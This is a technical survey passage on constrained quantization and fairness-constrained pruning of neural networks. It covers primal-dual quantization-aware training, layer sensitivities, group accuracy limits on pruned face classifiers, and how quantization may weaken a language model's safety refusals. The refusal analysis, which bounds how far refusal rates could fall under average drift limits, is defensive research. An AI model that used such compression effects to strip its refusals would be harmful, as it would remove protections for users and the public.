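Quantization-aware training usually keeps an unrounded copy of the weights, rounds it on every forward pass, and adjusts the unrounded copy to lower the rounded network's loss. On a grid with a spacing of 0.10, a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.20. A weight of 0.235 also rounds to 0.20, so the small change has no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero. The only exceptions are the midpoints between grid values, such as 0.15 and 0.25, where the rounded weight jumps and has no gradient at all. With ŵ for the rounded weight, the chain rule gives

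∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂ŵ)(∂ŵ/∂w) = 0 almost everywhere.

The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which sets ∂ŵ/∂w to 1. This often works well, but the optimizer no longer follows the gradient of the loss. *CAGE* (2025) notes that current convergence guarantees for such training leave a persistent error proportional to the quantization error.

Hounie and colleagues instead minimize the loss of the high-precision network f and require its quantized copy f^q to stay close to it. The copy still has zero gradient, but the distance also depends on f, which has an ordinary gradient. For example, if a weight w = 0.234 is quantized to ŵ = 0.20, the squared distance (w − ŵ)² has gradient 2 × 0.034 = 0.068, so a descent step moves w towards 0.20. However, this method doesn't directly minimize the loss of the quantized network, which is the one a developer deploys, so that network performs well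 only if f does and the two are close.

### The problem and the algorithm

The full problem is

minimize E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

subject to E[d_l(f_l(z), f_l^q(z))] ≤ ε_l for each layer l before the last,

and E[d(f(x), f^q(x))] ≤ ε_out.

Here z is the output of the quantized layers before layer l. Both versions of layer l receive the same z, so each layer's limit covers only the error that layer adds. The output limit is still necessary because errors can compound from layer to layer.

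The layer distance d_l is squared error. The output distance d is cross-entropy, −Σ f_i log f_i^q, which equals the KL divergence from f to f^q plus the entropy of f (its uncertainty). A limit of 0.2 therefore caps the average KL divergence at 0.2, but it can be met only if f's own predictions are confident on average. If f gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is at least 0.33, even if the quantized copy matches f exactly.

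Hounie and colleagues call their algorithm primal-dual quantization-aware training:

1. Set the layer multipliers to 0 and the output multiplier to 1.
2. For one pass through the training data, update the weights by gradient descent on ℓ + Σ λ_l(d_l − ε_l) + λ_out(d − ε_out).
3. Measure s, the average drift minus the tolerance, for every limit.
4. Update each multiplier by λ ← max(0, λ + η s), and return to step 2.

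They used a dual step size η of 0.01 and at most 100 passes. If the network exceeds a limit by 0.1 on every pass, that limit's multiplier grows by only 0.1 over the whole run. The output multiplier starts at 1 and changes just as slowly, so the output limit acts much like a fixed penalty with a weight of about 1 unless violations are much larger.

Hounie and colleagues argue that tolerances are easier to choose than penalty weights because tolerances have units. They suggest setting the tolerance for a layer's drift near the smallest positive number the format can represent, which is 1/(2ⁿ − 1) for n bits, or about 0.067 at 4 bits and 0.33 at 2 bits.

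### What strong duality assumes

Hounie and colleagues take their zero duality gap from the result by Chamon and colleagues, under four assumptions:

- **A1.** At every layer, some function stays strictly within the limits.
- **A2.** The number of possible labels is finite.
- **A3.** Within each class, no single input has positive probability.
- **A4.** The set of functions at every layer is decomposable, which means that it includes every function made by using one member on some inputs and another on the rest.

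A2 and A3 concern the data, so they do not depend on the size of the network. A4 holds for an ideal class such as all square-integrable functions, but it fails for a finite network, which cannot switch between two arbitrary functions along an arbitrary boundary. A1 usually holds for a high-capacity class, but a 1-bit network may be unable to meet a tight limit. A real network therefore has only the approximate guarantee from the previous section.

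A4 is doubtful for the layer limits even in the ideal problem. The layers before layer l are already quantized, and only finitely many low-precision versions of them exist. If those layers round two images to the same values, no later layer can give them different outputs, so some of the combinations that A4 requires are missing. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) weakens the assumption for sufficiently expressive networks, but a network of fixed size may not be expressive enough.

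### Multipliers as layer sensitivities

Let P*(ε_l) be the lowest loss achievable when layer l has tolerance ε_l and the other tolerances stay fixed. The sensitivity theorem states that, for any other tolerance ε′,

P*(ε′) ≥ P*(ε_l) − λ_l(ε′ − ε_l).

Loosening the limit by δ therefore lowers the best loss by at most λ_l δ, and tightening it by δ raises the best loss by at least λ_l δ.

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, every input is 1, and the grid spacing is 0.10. The loss is (w₁ − 0.24)² + 10(w₂ − 0.24)², so an error in layer 2 adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error in layer 1. Each layer's squared drift may be at most 0.0004, so each weight must lie within 0.02 of a grid value. Both weights would ideally be 0.24, but the nearest permitted value is 0.22. At 0.22, each weight is 0.02 from its ideal value and 0.02 from the grid, so the gradients of the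 loss and the constraint terms cancel when λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10.

Loosening layer 2's limit from 0.0004 to 0.0005 should lower the loss by at most 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, and the actual reduction is 0.00089. An extra bit makes a larger change because it roughly halves the grid spacing to 0.05. A weight of 0.24 is then only 0.01 from a grid value and no longer has to move.

| Layer given an extra bit | Loss of f | Loss of quantized copy |
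|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0044 | 0.0176 |
| Layer 1 (λ = 1) | 0.0040 | 0.0161 |
| Layer 2 (λ = 10) | 0.0004 | 0.0026 |

The extra bit is worth ten times as much in the layer with the larger multiplier. This comparison depends on measuring both layers' drift on the same scale. If the same network were written with layer 2's outputs ten times larger, that layer's squared drift would be 100 times larger and its multiplier would be 100 times smaller, at 0.1. Layer 1 would then wrongly appear more sensitive.

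*Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) describes the usual way to assign bits as a knapsack problem, in which a developer chooses a bit width for each layer to minimize the total weighted error within a size budget. Many methods weight the errors using the curvature of the loss. Multipliers are an alternative that training produces directly, without a separate search.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared it with DoReFa, an established form of quantization-aware training, and used DoReFa's rounding rule for both methods. The first and last layers stayed in high precision. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy, in percent, over five runs.

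| Bits | DoReFa | Output limit only | Output and layer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 91.34 ± 0.24 | 91.51 ± 0.27 | 91.47 ± 0.13 |
| 4 | 91.38 ± 0.16 | 91.20 ± 0.14 | 91.48 ± 0.23 |
| 2 | 89.38 ± 0.34 | 89.43 ± 0.24 | 89.63 ± 0.14 |
| 1 | 84.91 ± 0.36 | 85.29 ± 0.27 | 85.52 ± 0.33 |

The unquantized network scored 91.50%. The 4-bit network with only an output limit scored 0.18 points below the baseline, although Hounie and colleagues describe both versions of their method as better than the baseline at every precision. The only gain that clearly exceeds the variation between runs is 0.61 points, at 1 bit with both kinds of limit. The layer limits also cut the drift inside the network roughly tenfold.

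Tighter limits did not make the quantized network more accurate at low precision. At 1 bit, accuracy rose from 84.08% to 85.37% as the output tolerance increased from 0.5 to 1.5, and from 83.5% to 85.40% as the layer tolerance increased from 0.0125 to 1. A developer who picks the tolerance with the best accuracy is using it as a tuning setting, much like a penalty weight. The accuracy figures also don't show which limits the trained networks met. In one 2-bit run, one multiplier levelled off once the network met the corresponding limit, while another oscillated increasingly widely.

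For selective quantization, Hounie and colleagues sorted the layers by their final multipliers and kept some of them in high precision. Keeping the layers with the largest multipliers in high precision raised training accuracy more than keeping those with the smallest, as the theorem would suggest. They did not plot test accuracy or compare the ranking with one based on curvature, so the experiment supports using multipliers to rank layers but does not show that this works better than existing methods.

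### Whether a limit on drift protects refusals

Hounie and colleagues first define the output limit for each input, then replace it with a limit on the average to reduce the influence of "unlikely or pathological cases". This is reasonable for photographs, but it would also reduce the influence of rare but dangerous requests, such as one for help with a nerve agent.

By Pinsker's inequality, if two models' distributions over whole answers differ by a KL divergence of D, the probability of any event, such as a refusal, differs by at most √(D/2). If harmful prompts make up 1% of the total, the ε/π rule from the first section means that an average limit of 0.01 allows an average divergence of 1 on those prompts. The refusal rate on these prompts could then fall by up to √(1/2), or 71 percentage points.

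*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models kept their baseline accuracy on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval while their KL divergence stayed below 0.01. None of those tests measures refusals, so the results don't show whether a limit this small preserves refusal behavior.

A limit on a layer's average drift can also miss large errors on rare harmful prompts. Suppose an input to a layer is 0.01 on ordinary prompts and 1 on harmful ones, and rounding changes its weight by 0.5. The squared output error is 0.000025 on ordinary prompts and 0.25 on harmful ones. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the average is about 0.0025, far below the suggested 4-bit tolerance of 0.067. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, found that lower average drift can fail to help even on ordinary text. They made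 560 changes to a 3-bit AWQ model, each of which reduced one layer's error on the calibration data, but 413 of them made the model worse at predicting new text from the same source. Their remedy minimizes the worst error over a range of possible shifts in the layer's inputs, which would cover some unfamiliar prompts but sets no limit on refusals.

Quantization also disproportionately removes rare knowledge. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, used 4-bit quantization on the signals passing between layers. Facts that none of the other test models knew disappeared six to eight times as often as facts that all of them knew. This result concerns facts rather than refusals, but it fits the same pattern.

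Distance is also a poor guide among models that are already close to the original. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantized copies of one language model. Across all 28, copies with a larger KL divergence tended to have lower test scores (a rank correlation of −0.72), but among the 17 closest copies the correlation was zero. In that group, divergence still correlated with how many answers changed between right and wrong (0.94). Kadadekar similarly found that neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as others, but this difference did not distinguish the copies that had lost refusals from those that had not.

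The multipliers have the same limitation because they measure the effect of drift on average loss. A layer that matters only for refusals can have a multiplier near zero and end up with the fewest bits. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can affect retrieval, the ability to find information in a supplied text. Assigning bits by their effect on retrieval captured 60–76% of the benefit of a full extra bit while using half as many extra bits, against 33–53% when bits were assigned by reconstruction error. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) likewise assigns bits according to whether the changes that would reverse a model's decision about someone still work after quantization.

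### Averaging over harmful prompts only

A developer could add a separate limit,

E_harmful[KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p^q(·|x))] ≤ ε_harm,

where p₀ is the original model, p^q is the quantized one, and the average covers harmful prompts only. A tolerance of 0.01 would then allow the refusal rate to fall by at most 7 points instead of 71. Guaranteeing a fall of no more than 2 points would take a tolerance of 0.0008.

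For this constraint to preserve refusals, the original model has to refuse reliably and stay frozen. In Hounie and colleagues' method, f changes during training, so f and its quantized copy could both stop refusing while staying close to each other.

An average over only the harmful prompts can still hide a fall in refusals on some of them. If 5% of the harmful prompts concern chemical weapons, an overall tolerance of 0.01 permits an average divergence of 0.2 on that group, enough for refusals to fall by 32 percentage points. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023) extends the duality theory to limits on the worst-affected share of cases, and *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets limits for individual prompts when fine-tuning language models. The developer would also need a divergence limit for harmless prompts to prevent over-refusal,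 and enough harmful examples to estimate the average.

No one appears to have published a quantization experiment that sets an explicit limit on drift averaged over harmful prompts alone. The closest is *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which keeps drift small only on harmless prompts and uses a fixed penalty to push the model's internal response to harmful prompts away from its response to harmless ones. It starts with models that have weakened refusals after fine-tuning, so staying close to the starting model on harmful prompts would preserve the weakness it is meant to repair.

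## Pruning with a limit on each group's loss of accuracy

Researchers who prune image classifiers have come closer than those in the previous section to constraining behaviour itself, because they set limits on what each group of people loses. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, define the excessive loss of a group a as

R(a) = J(w̄; D_a) − J(w; D_a).

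Here w is the original network's weights, w̄ is the pruned network's, and J(·; D_a) is the average loss on the group's examples. If pruning raises the loss from 0.30 to 0.50 for one group and from 0.20 to 0.25 for another, their excessive losses are 0.20 and 0.05. Tran and colleagues measure unfairness by the largest difference in excessive loss between any two groups, here 0.15. By this definition, pruning is perfectly fair if it raises every group's loss by the same amount, however unequal their losses were before pruning.

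### Early evidence of uneven damage

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 copies of an ImageNet classifier at each level of compression. They tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

| Compression | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant difference |
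|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 |
| 16-bit quantization | 76.65 | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantization | 76.46 | 119 |

The significance threshold was 5%, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. The counts for 30% pruning and 16-bit quantization are barely above this chance level, but those for heavy pruning are far above it. Some classes did better than the average and others worse, and the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

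Unpruned networks also did poorly on the images where they disagreed with pruned ones, classifying about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues showed a sample of images to 85 people, who judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images the networks disagreed on and 9% of the others. Some of what pruning removes may therefore be the network's memorization of odd or mislabelled images.

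Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, measured how pruning affects different groups of people. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but it raised the rate at which the network wrongly labelled men as blond by a relative 50%, compared with 6% for women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%.

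The men's false-positive rate rose from 0.93% to 1.39%, and the women's from 4.12% to 4.38%. The overall error rate grew by about a quarter for both sexes, which lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for women and 0.6 for men. A limit on lost accuracy would therefore have caught the women's loss but missed the rise in men's false positives. The group a constraint protects can depend on which error it limits and whether it measures the increase in percentage points or as a proportion.

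### Why small groups tend to lose more

Tran and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on the excessive loss. Let d be the distance that pruning moves the weights, ‖w̄ − w‖. Then

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ d + ½ c_a d² + terms of order d³.

Here g_a is the gradient of the group's loss at the trained weights, and c_a is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of that loss (its matrix of second derivatives). The eigenvalue c_a measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the direction where it curves most.

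Training stops where the gradient over the whole dataset is close to zero, but the gradients for individual groups can still be nonzero if they cancel out. If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B makes up 10%, then 0.9g_A + 0.1g_B = 0, so B's gradient is nine times as long as A's. Suppose the gradients have lengths 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the curvatures are 2 and 10, and pruning moves the weights by 0.1. Ignoring the last term, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for A and 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14 for B. If heavier pruning moves the weights by 0.2, the bounds become 0.06 and 0.38, so the difference between them grows from 0.12 to 0.32.

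The curvature depends partly on how close a group's examples lie to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another. In a two-class classifier, an example with predicted probability p contributes in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it is about 25 times as large for the uncertain prediction as for the confident one. Groups on which the network was already inaccurate tend to have larger gradients and larger curvature.

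Tran and colleagues found the expected pattern in UTKFace, a set of face photographs labeled by ethnicity, age and gender. The White group makes up about 42% of the images and the group called Others about 7%. As the researchers removed more weights from a network that predicts ethnicity, accuracy on the White group held steady, then rose at high pruning rates. Accuracy on Others started much lower and fell steeply.

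The bound is better at explaining this pattern than at predicting the size of a loss. It gives the damage from moving the weights in the worst direction, but pruning may move them in a different one. Removing 90% of a network's weights is also a large change, so the terms the bound neglects may dominate. And the cancellation argument for which gradient is longer applies only when there are two groups. With three, the gradients of two large groups could cancel each other and leave the small group with a gradient of zero.

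### Making the groups' losses equal

The analysis suggests training under a constraint that gives all groups the same gradient length and the same curvature. Computing both for every group at every step takes more than ten times as long as the simpler constraint that Tran and colleagues adopted:

minimize J(w; D) subject to J(w; D_a) = J(w; D) for every group a.

They enforce the constraint with Lagrange multipliers, and they tried imposing it on the original network before pruning, on the pruned network during retraining, and on both. In every case they chose which weights to remove by ordinary magnitude pruning, which doesn't take groups into account. Imposing the constraint after pruning often gave fairer results than imposing it before, especially at high pruning rates. It is also the only option for a developer who downloads a finished model and lacks the resources to retrain it at full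 size.

In one test by Tran and colleagues, the constraint lowered overall accuracy considerably, although they describe the constrained models as comparable in accuracy to ordinary pruned ones. The test used a small network to predict ethnicity, with age bands as the groups. At 90% pruning, the constraint reduced the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups from 13.4 points to 5.0, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% pruning, it lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points and slightly increased the difference between groups, from 15.2 to 16.3 points.

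The constraint also differs from the definition that motivated it. Suppose the original losses are 0.2 for one group and 0.5 for another, and the pruned network's loss is 0.5 for both. The constraint is satisfied, but the first group has an excessive loss of 0.3 and the second has none. People in either group would also learn little from a loss of 0.5, and because the constraint requires exact equality, there is no tolerance to set.

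### The excess accuracy gap

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, wrote the limit in terms of accuracy and measured it against the original model. For each group g they define the accuracy gap Δ_g as the original model's accuracy on that group minus the pruned model's. Δ is the same difference over the whole dataset. The excess accuracy gap is ψ_g = Δ_g − Δ, and the problem is

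minimize L(w) subject to ψ_g ≤ ε for every group g.

Suppose pruning lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 88% and one group's accuracy from 80% to 73%. Then Δ is 2 points, Δ_g is 7 points, and the excess gap is 5 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the model is not feasible. At 88% overall accuracy, the group would need at least 76% to meet the limit. If overall accuracy had fallen to 85%, the excess gap would be 2 points and the same 73% would pass. The optimizer can therefore meet the limit by lowering accuracy for everyone else, and only the task loss penalizes this.

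The limit is only an upper one, so a group may lose much less accuracy than the average, or gain some. Hashemizadeh and colleagues considered requiring ψ_g to lie between −ε and ε, but did not test it. They expected this range to be so narrow compared with the noise in the estimates that most batches would appear to violate the constraint and the multipliers would never stop growing. They also tried a single limit on the difference between the most and least damaged groups. It worked with the five ethnic groups in UTKFace, but with 100 groups they found no feasible model. At each step, such a limit adjusts the weights based on only two groups.

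As in the later stage of Tran and colleagues' method, the constraint applies while the remaining weights are retrained. Magnitude pruning removes a share of the smallest weights in each of the first 15 passes through the data, without regard to groups.

### Accuracy for the multipliers, loss for the weights

Accuracy, like a count of harmful answers, has no useful gradient, so the weight update uses a surrogate that replaces the fall in accuracy in ψ_g with the increase in loss. The multiplier updates still use the true gap.

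If the surrogate drove both updates, the multipliers would respond to changes that don't affect anyone's result. In a two-class problem, raising the probability of an image's correct class from 0.51 to 0.95 reduces its loss from 0.67 to 0.05, but the image was already classified correctly. A network could satisfy a limit on the group's loss by becoming more certain about such images while still misclassifying the others.

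The original model's losses are constants, so they vanish from the gradient. What remains is a reweighting of the training examples. If p_g is a group's share of the data, its share of the total weight becomes

p_g(1 − Σλ) + λ_g,

where Σλ is the sum of all the multipliers. For example, a multiplier of 0.1 on the Others group, with all other multipliers at zero, raises its weight from 7% to 16.3% and lowers the White group's from 42% to 37.8%. Constrained training thus amounts to giving some groups' examples extra weight and adjusting that weight automatically until the limit holds.

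### Estimates for small groups

A training batch in the UTKFace experiments contained 128 images, about 9 of which would be from the Others group. If the network's true accuracy on that group is 90%, an estimate from 9 images has a standard error of 10 points, which is too large to judge a tolerance of 1 or 2 points. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, has 100 classes, so a batch of 128 contains no images of a given class more than a quarter of the time.

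Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore keep a replay buffer for each group, which records whether the network was right on the group's 40 most recent examples. This reduces the standard error in the example above to 4.7 points. That is still larger than the tolerance, but successive estimates share most of their examples, so the multiplier moves smoothly and many of the errors average out. However, some of these records are out of date because they come from earlier versions of the network. For a CIFAR-100 class, 40 examples go back about 31 batches.

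The buffers helped most when Hashemizadeh and colleagues added them to Tran and colleagues' equal-loss constraint. On CIFAR-100 with 92.5% of weights removed, the buffers lowered the largest excess gap in training from 9.8 points to 5.7. With the limit on the accuracy gap, they lowered it only from 1.7 to 1.6. The whole procedure took about 2% longer than ordinary retraining.

The buffers also change the constraint slightly, because the algorithm weights each group's buffer equally when it estimates the pruned network's overall accuracy, but computes the original network's accuracy over the whole dataset. In UTKFace, the group Others counts for a fifth of the pruned network's average and 7% of the original's, so the estimated gap can differ from the one in the definition.

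### Limits met in training

Hashemizadeh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary retraining and with the equal-loss constraint plus buffers. FairFace, another set of face photographs, has seven racial groups. For UTKFace, they combined five ethnic groups with two genders to make ten groups. In CIFAR-100, each class was its own group, so there were 100 constraints. The table gives the largest excess gap, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

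| Task, weights removed and tolerance | Retraining | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 99%, tolerance 2 | Ordinary | 2.3 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| | Equal losses | 2.6 | 2.4 | 65.1 |
| | Limit on the gap | 1.8 | 2.0 | 65.2 |
| UTKFace, 92.5%, tolerance 3 | Ordinary | 30.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| | Equal losses | 8.6 | 3.3 | 78.7 |
| | Limit on the gap | 2.3 | 3.3 | 79.5 |
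| CIFAR-100, 92.5%, tolerance 2 | Ordinary | 3.0 | 14.3 | 64.9 |
| | Equal losses | 5.7 | 13.3 | 65.3 |
| | Limit on the gap | 1.6 | 13.8 | 64.8 |

On the training data, the limit kept the gap within tolerance in all three tasks. The most impressive result was on UTKFace, where ordinary retraining left one group almost 31 points worse off than the average. The limit lowered overall training accuracy there by 1.7 points, from 95.1% to 93.4%. The FairFace result is less impressive because ordinary retraining missed the tolerance by only 0.3 points with 99% of the weights removed.

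Hashemizadeh and colleagues also quote results for FairGRAPE, a method by Lin, Kim and Joo that decides which weights to remove by scoring each weight's importance to each group. It changes the pruning step itself but sets no limit on any group's loss of accuracy. On FairFace its accuracy was 65.1%, but its largest test gap was 10.7 points, about five times that of ordinary retraining. The comparison is indirect, because Hashemizadeh and colleagues took the figures from the original publication. On a different FairFace task, predicting gender, FairGRAPE's largest test gap was 1.0 point, about the same as the other methods'. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues timed the FairGRAPE code on UTKFace, it took more than 90 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

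The evidence that the tolerances control the gaps is weaker than the table suggests. Hashemizadeh and colleagues chose each tolerance by running ordinary retraining, measuring its largest gap, and picking a number below that. The constrained models did not always meet it. On CIFAR-100 with 95% of weights removed, the largest training gap was 5.7 points against a tolerance of 5. On UTKFace with five ethnic groups and 92.5% removed, the gap was 1.1 points against a tolerance of 1. In the UTKFace task they also tried tolerances of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 points and got gaps of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.9, so the tolerance had no visible effect on the gap. They read this as robustness to the setting, but a developer who tightens a limit expects the model to change.

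### Why the limits failed on test data

On CIFAR-100, the largest gap was 1.6 points on training images and 13.8 on test images, and the constraint did not detectably change the test gap. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried failed to prevent uneven losses of accuracy across groups on unseen data, and they believe they were the first to document this problem.

Their accuracy figures for the five ethnic groups in UTKFace, with 92.5% of weights removed, reveal much of the cause.

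| Group | Training: original | Training: ordinary | Training: limited | Test: original | Test: ordinary | Test: limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.8 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Black | 99.7 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| Asian | 99.9 | 98.2 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Indian | 99.8 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 80.7 | 73.8 | 76.3 |
| Others | 99.5 | 69.4 | 95.4 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 31.8 |

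The original network classified 99.5% of the Others images correctly in training but only 29.2% in testing. It had memorised the training faces without learning a rule that works on new ones, perhaps because Others is not a coherent category. Lin, Kim and Joo excluded the group from their own experiments as ambiguous. Pruning removed much of what the network had memorised, and training accuracy on the group fell by 30 points. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points because the network had learned little that applied to new faces.

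The constraint depends on accuracy on the training data. It raised training accuracy on Others by 26 points and lowered it for every other group, but it raised test accuracy on Others by only about 3 points. Under ordinary retraining, the Indian group lost the most test accuracy, 6.9 points. Its loss in training had been smaller than average, so its constraint was slack and gave it no extra weight. The largest test gap still shrank in this task, from 2.5 points to 1.3, so the constraint had some benefit, though not in the way it was designed to work.

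CIFAR-100 is a more extreme case. With 90% of weights removed, even ordinary retraining got 99.9% of the training images right. Its largest training gap was 0.4 points, well inside the tolerance of 1, so the constraint had nothing to correct. The largest test gap was 12.9 points with ordinary retraining and 12.5 with the constraint.

Part of the test gap may be sampling noise. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. If pruning harmed every class equally, but the original and pruned networks differed on whether they got an image right in 20% of cases, each class's measured gap would still vary with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The largest of the 100 gaps would be about 11 points above the average. The true disparity could therefore be much smaller than 13.8 points. This test set is also too small to confirm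 that a model meets a 2-point limit for each class.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy predates *Balancing Act*. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) splits the training data in two, using the first half to learn the weights and the second to adjust the multipliers in response to constraint violations. A network with millions of weights can memorise the first half, but it can fit the second only through the multipliers, and there is just one multiplier per constraint.

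For a simplified version of the method, they prove a bound on the constraint error that depends on the number of constraints and held-out examples, but not on the size of the network. With 10,000 held-out examples, 5 constraints on quantities between 0 and 1, a discretization error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 4.5 percentage points. With 100 constraints, it is about 19 points. A constraint on a group that makes up 7% of the data has a wider range, which multiplies the bound by roughly 14, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for small groups.

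The experiments are more encouraging. On COMPAS, the reoffending data from an earlier section, the largest violation on test data fell from 3.8 points to 0.4 when Cotter and colleagues set the multipliers using held-out data instead of the training data. It also fell on data about income and crime in US communities, but stayed at about 7 points on a Google dataset of business listings. The error rate rose by 2.5 points on COMPAS and by 1.3 and 2.6 points on the other two datasets where the method helped. Some of that increase is presumably due to training the weights on half as much data. The resulting classifier also chooses at random among several stored models, which is inconvenient for compression.

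No one appears to have tried this on a pruned network. In the UTKFace example, held-out images would probably have shown that the Others group had lost little accuracy and that the Indian group needed more weight. But the network would still have had to learn from training images of Indian faces, and it already classified 96% of those correctly. Splitting the data would also leave fewer images of the smallest groups for both training and measuring accuracy.

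More recent work has mostly tried to reduce uneven damage without setting a limit on it. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed 80% of the weights from every layer of a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. The network lost 16 points of accuracy and became much worse at recognising 17 of the types. Its first layer had only 192 weights, of which 38 survived, and almost half of that layer's filters lost all their inputs. Keeping all 192 weights, or applying one size threshold across the whole network, prevented nearly all the damage. Macro-F1, a score that counts every class equally, then fell by 0.013 instead of 0.271.

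A developer should check for this kind of fault before adding any constraint, since fixing it takes almost no effort. The fault can't explain the gaps reported in *Balancing Act*, because the first and last layers were left unpruned there. Biswas also sees the finding as adding to the work on large image networks, and accepts that pruning inherently causes some uneven damage.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) instead uses a layer that adjusts the network's outputs to satisfy a chosen fairness rule, in deployment as well as in training. This would avoid the failure to generalize for rules about the outputs themselves, such as equal approval rates for two groups. Such a layer could not directly limit an accuracy gap, because the gap depends on the correct answers, which are unknown at prediction time. The paper does not cover pruning.

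### Whether the original model is a fair baseline

A limit on the excess gap leaves the original model's inequality in place. On FairFace test images, the original network correctly identified 86.4% of Black women and 47.7% of Middle Eastern women. After pruning under the constraint, it correctly identified 80.1% and 43.3%. Judged by the excess gap, Middle Eastern women fared better than Black women, because the network's accuracy on them fell by 4.4 points rather than 6.3.

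Hashemizadeh and colleagues defend the choice by saying that they are addressing the effect of pruning, which is a separate question from whether the original model was fair. This defense has some merit. An engineer who compresses a model that others have trained and approved can reasonably be responsible for not making it less fair, and may lack the data or authority to do more. A smaller network may also be able to reach equal accuracy across groups only by doing worse on the groups it serves well, which is roughly what happened in Tran and colleagues' test at 90% pruning.

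The argument is weaker when the original model is a poor standard. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that both compressed and uncompressed networks tend to exaggerate the associations between groups and attributes in their training data. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026), a speech recogniser got 27.2% of words wrong for Black speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers before any pruning. When Kolluri and colleagues removed two of the 32 layers in its audio encoder and retrained the part that connects the encoder to the language model, the overall error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%. The rate for Black speakers rose to 28.1%, and they were the only group whose results became significantly worse.

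The excess gap in word errors for Black speakers is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points, so a tolerance of 2 points would accept a model that is worse for the group it already served worst. With eight layers removed, the excess gap is 7.8 points and the model would fail. Kolluri and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the differences between accents did not clearly widen on a second set of recordings, so the damage may vary between datasets.

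A pruned model can also break the limit because it is fairer than the original. For example, if the original has accuracies of 90% and 70% on two groups of equal size, its overall accuracy is 80%. A pruned model with accuracies of 89% and 81% has an overall accuracy of 85%. The first group has lost 1 point while the average has gained 5, so that group's excess gap is 6 points, which breaks a 2-point limit. A pruned model with accuracies of 80% and 60% meets the limit, because both groups have lost 10 points and neither has an excess gap.

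Equalizing the groups' losses would favour the first of these models. But if one group's examples are ambiguous or mislabelled, as those in Others may be, equality might be achievable only by making the model worse for everyone else. Hashemizadeh and colleagues note that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, and that developers can add further constraints to the paper's own. For example, they could add a floor of 75% accuracy for every group, which would reject the model with 80% and 60%. If the floor replaced the limit on the gap, it would also accept the model with 89% and 81%. Kolluri and colleagues similarly recommend making the worst-served group's error rate an explicit criterion for deploying speech recognition.

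## Adding a safety or fairness term to the quantization loss

The pruning methods in the previous section set a limit on how much accuracy a group may lose. Researchers who quantize language models have mostly instead added a safety or fairness term to the quantization loss, with a weight chosen in advance. This often improves on ordinary quantization, but it doesn't let developers specify how much harm or bias is acceptable.

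### Choosing among rounding errors

A safety-tuned chat model starts as a pre-trained model, which continues any text it receives, and is then trained to refuse. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that quantization can undo part of this training and return the model to its earlier behaviour. The paper's method, renamed Contrastive Alignment Quantization in a 2026 revision, keeps the quantized copy close to the safety-tuned model and pushes it away from the pre-trained one.

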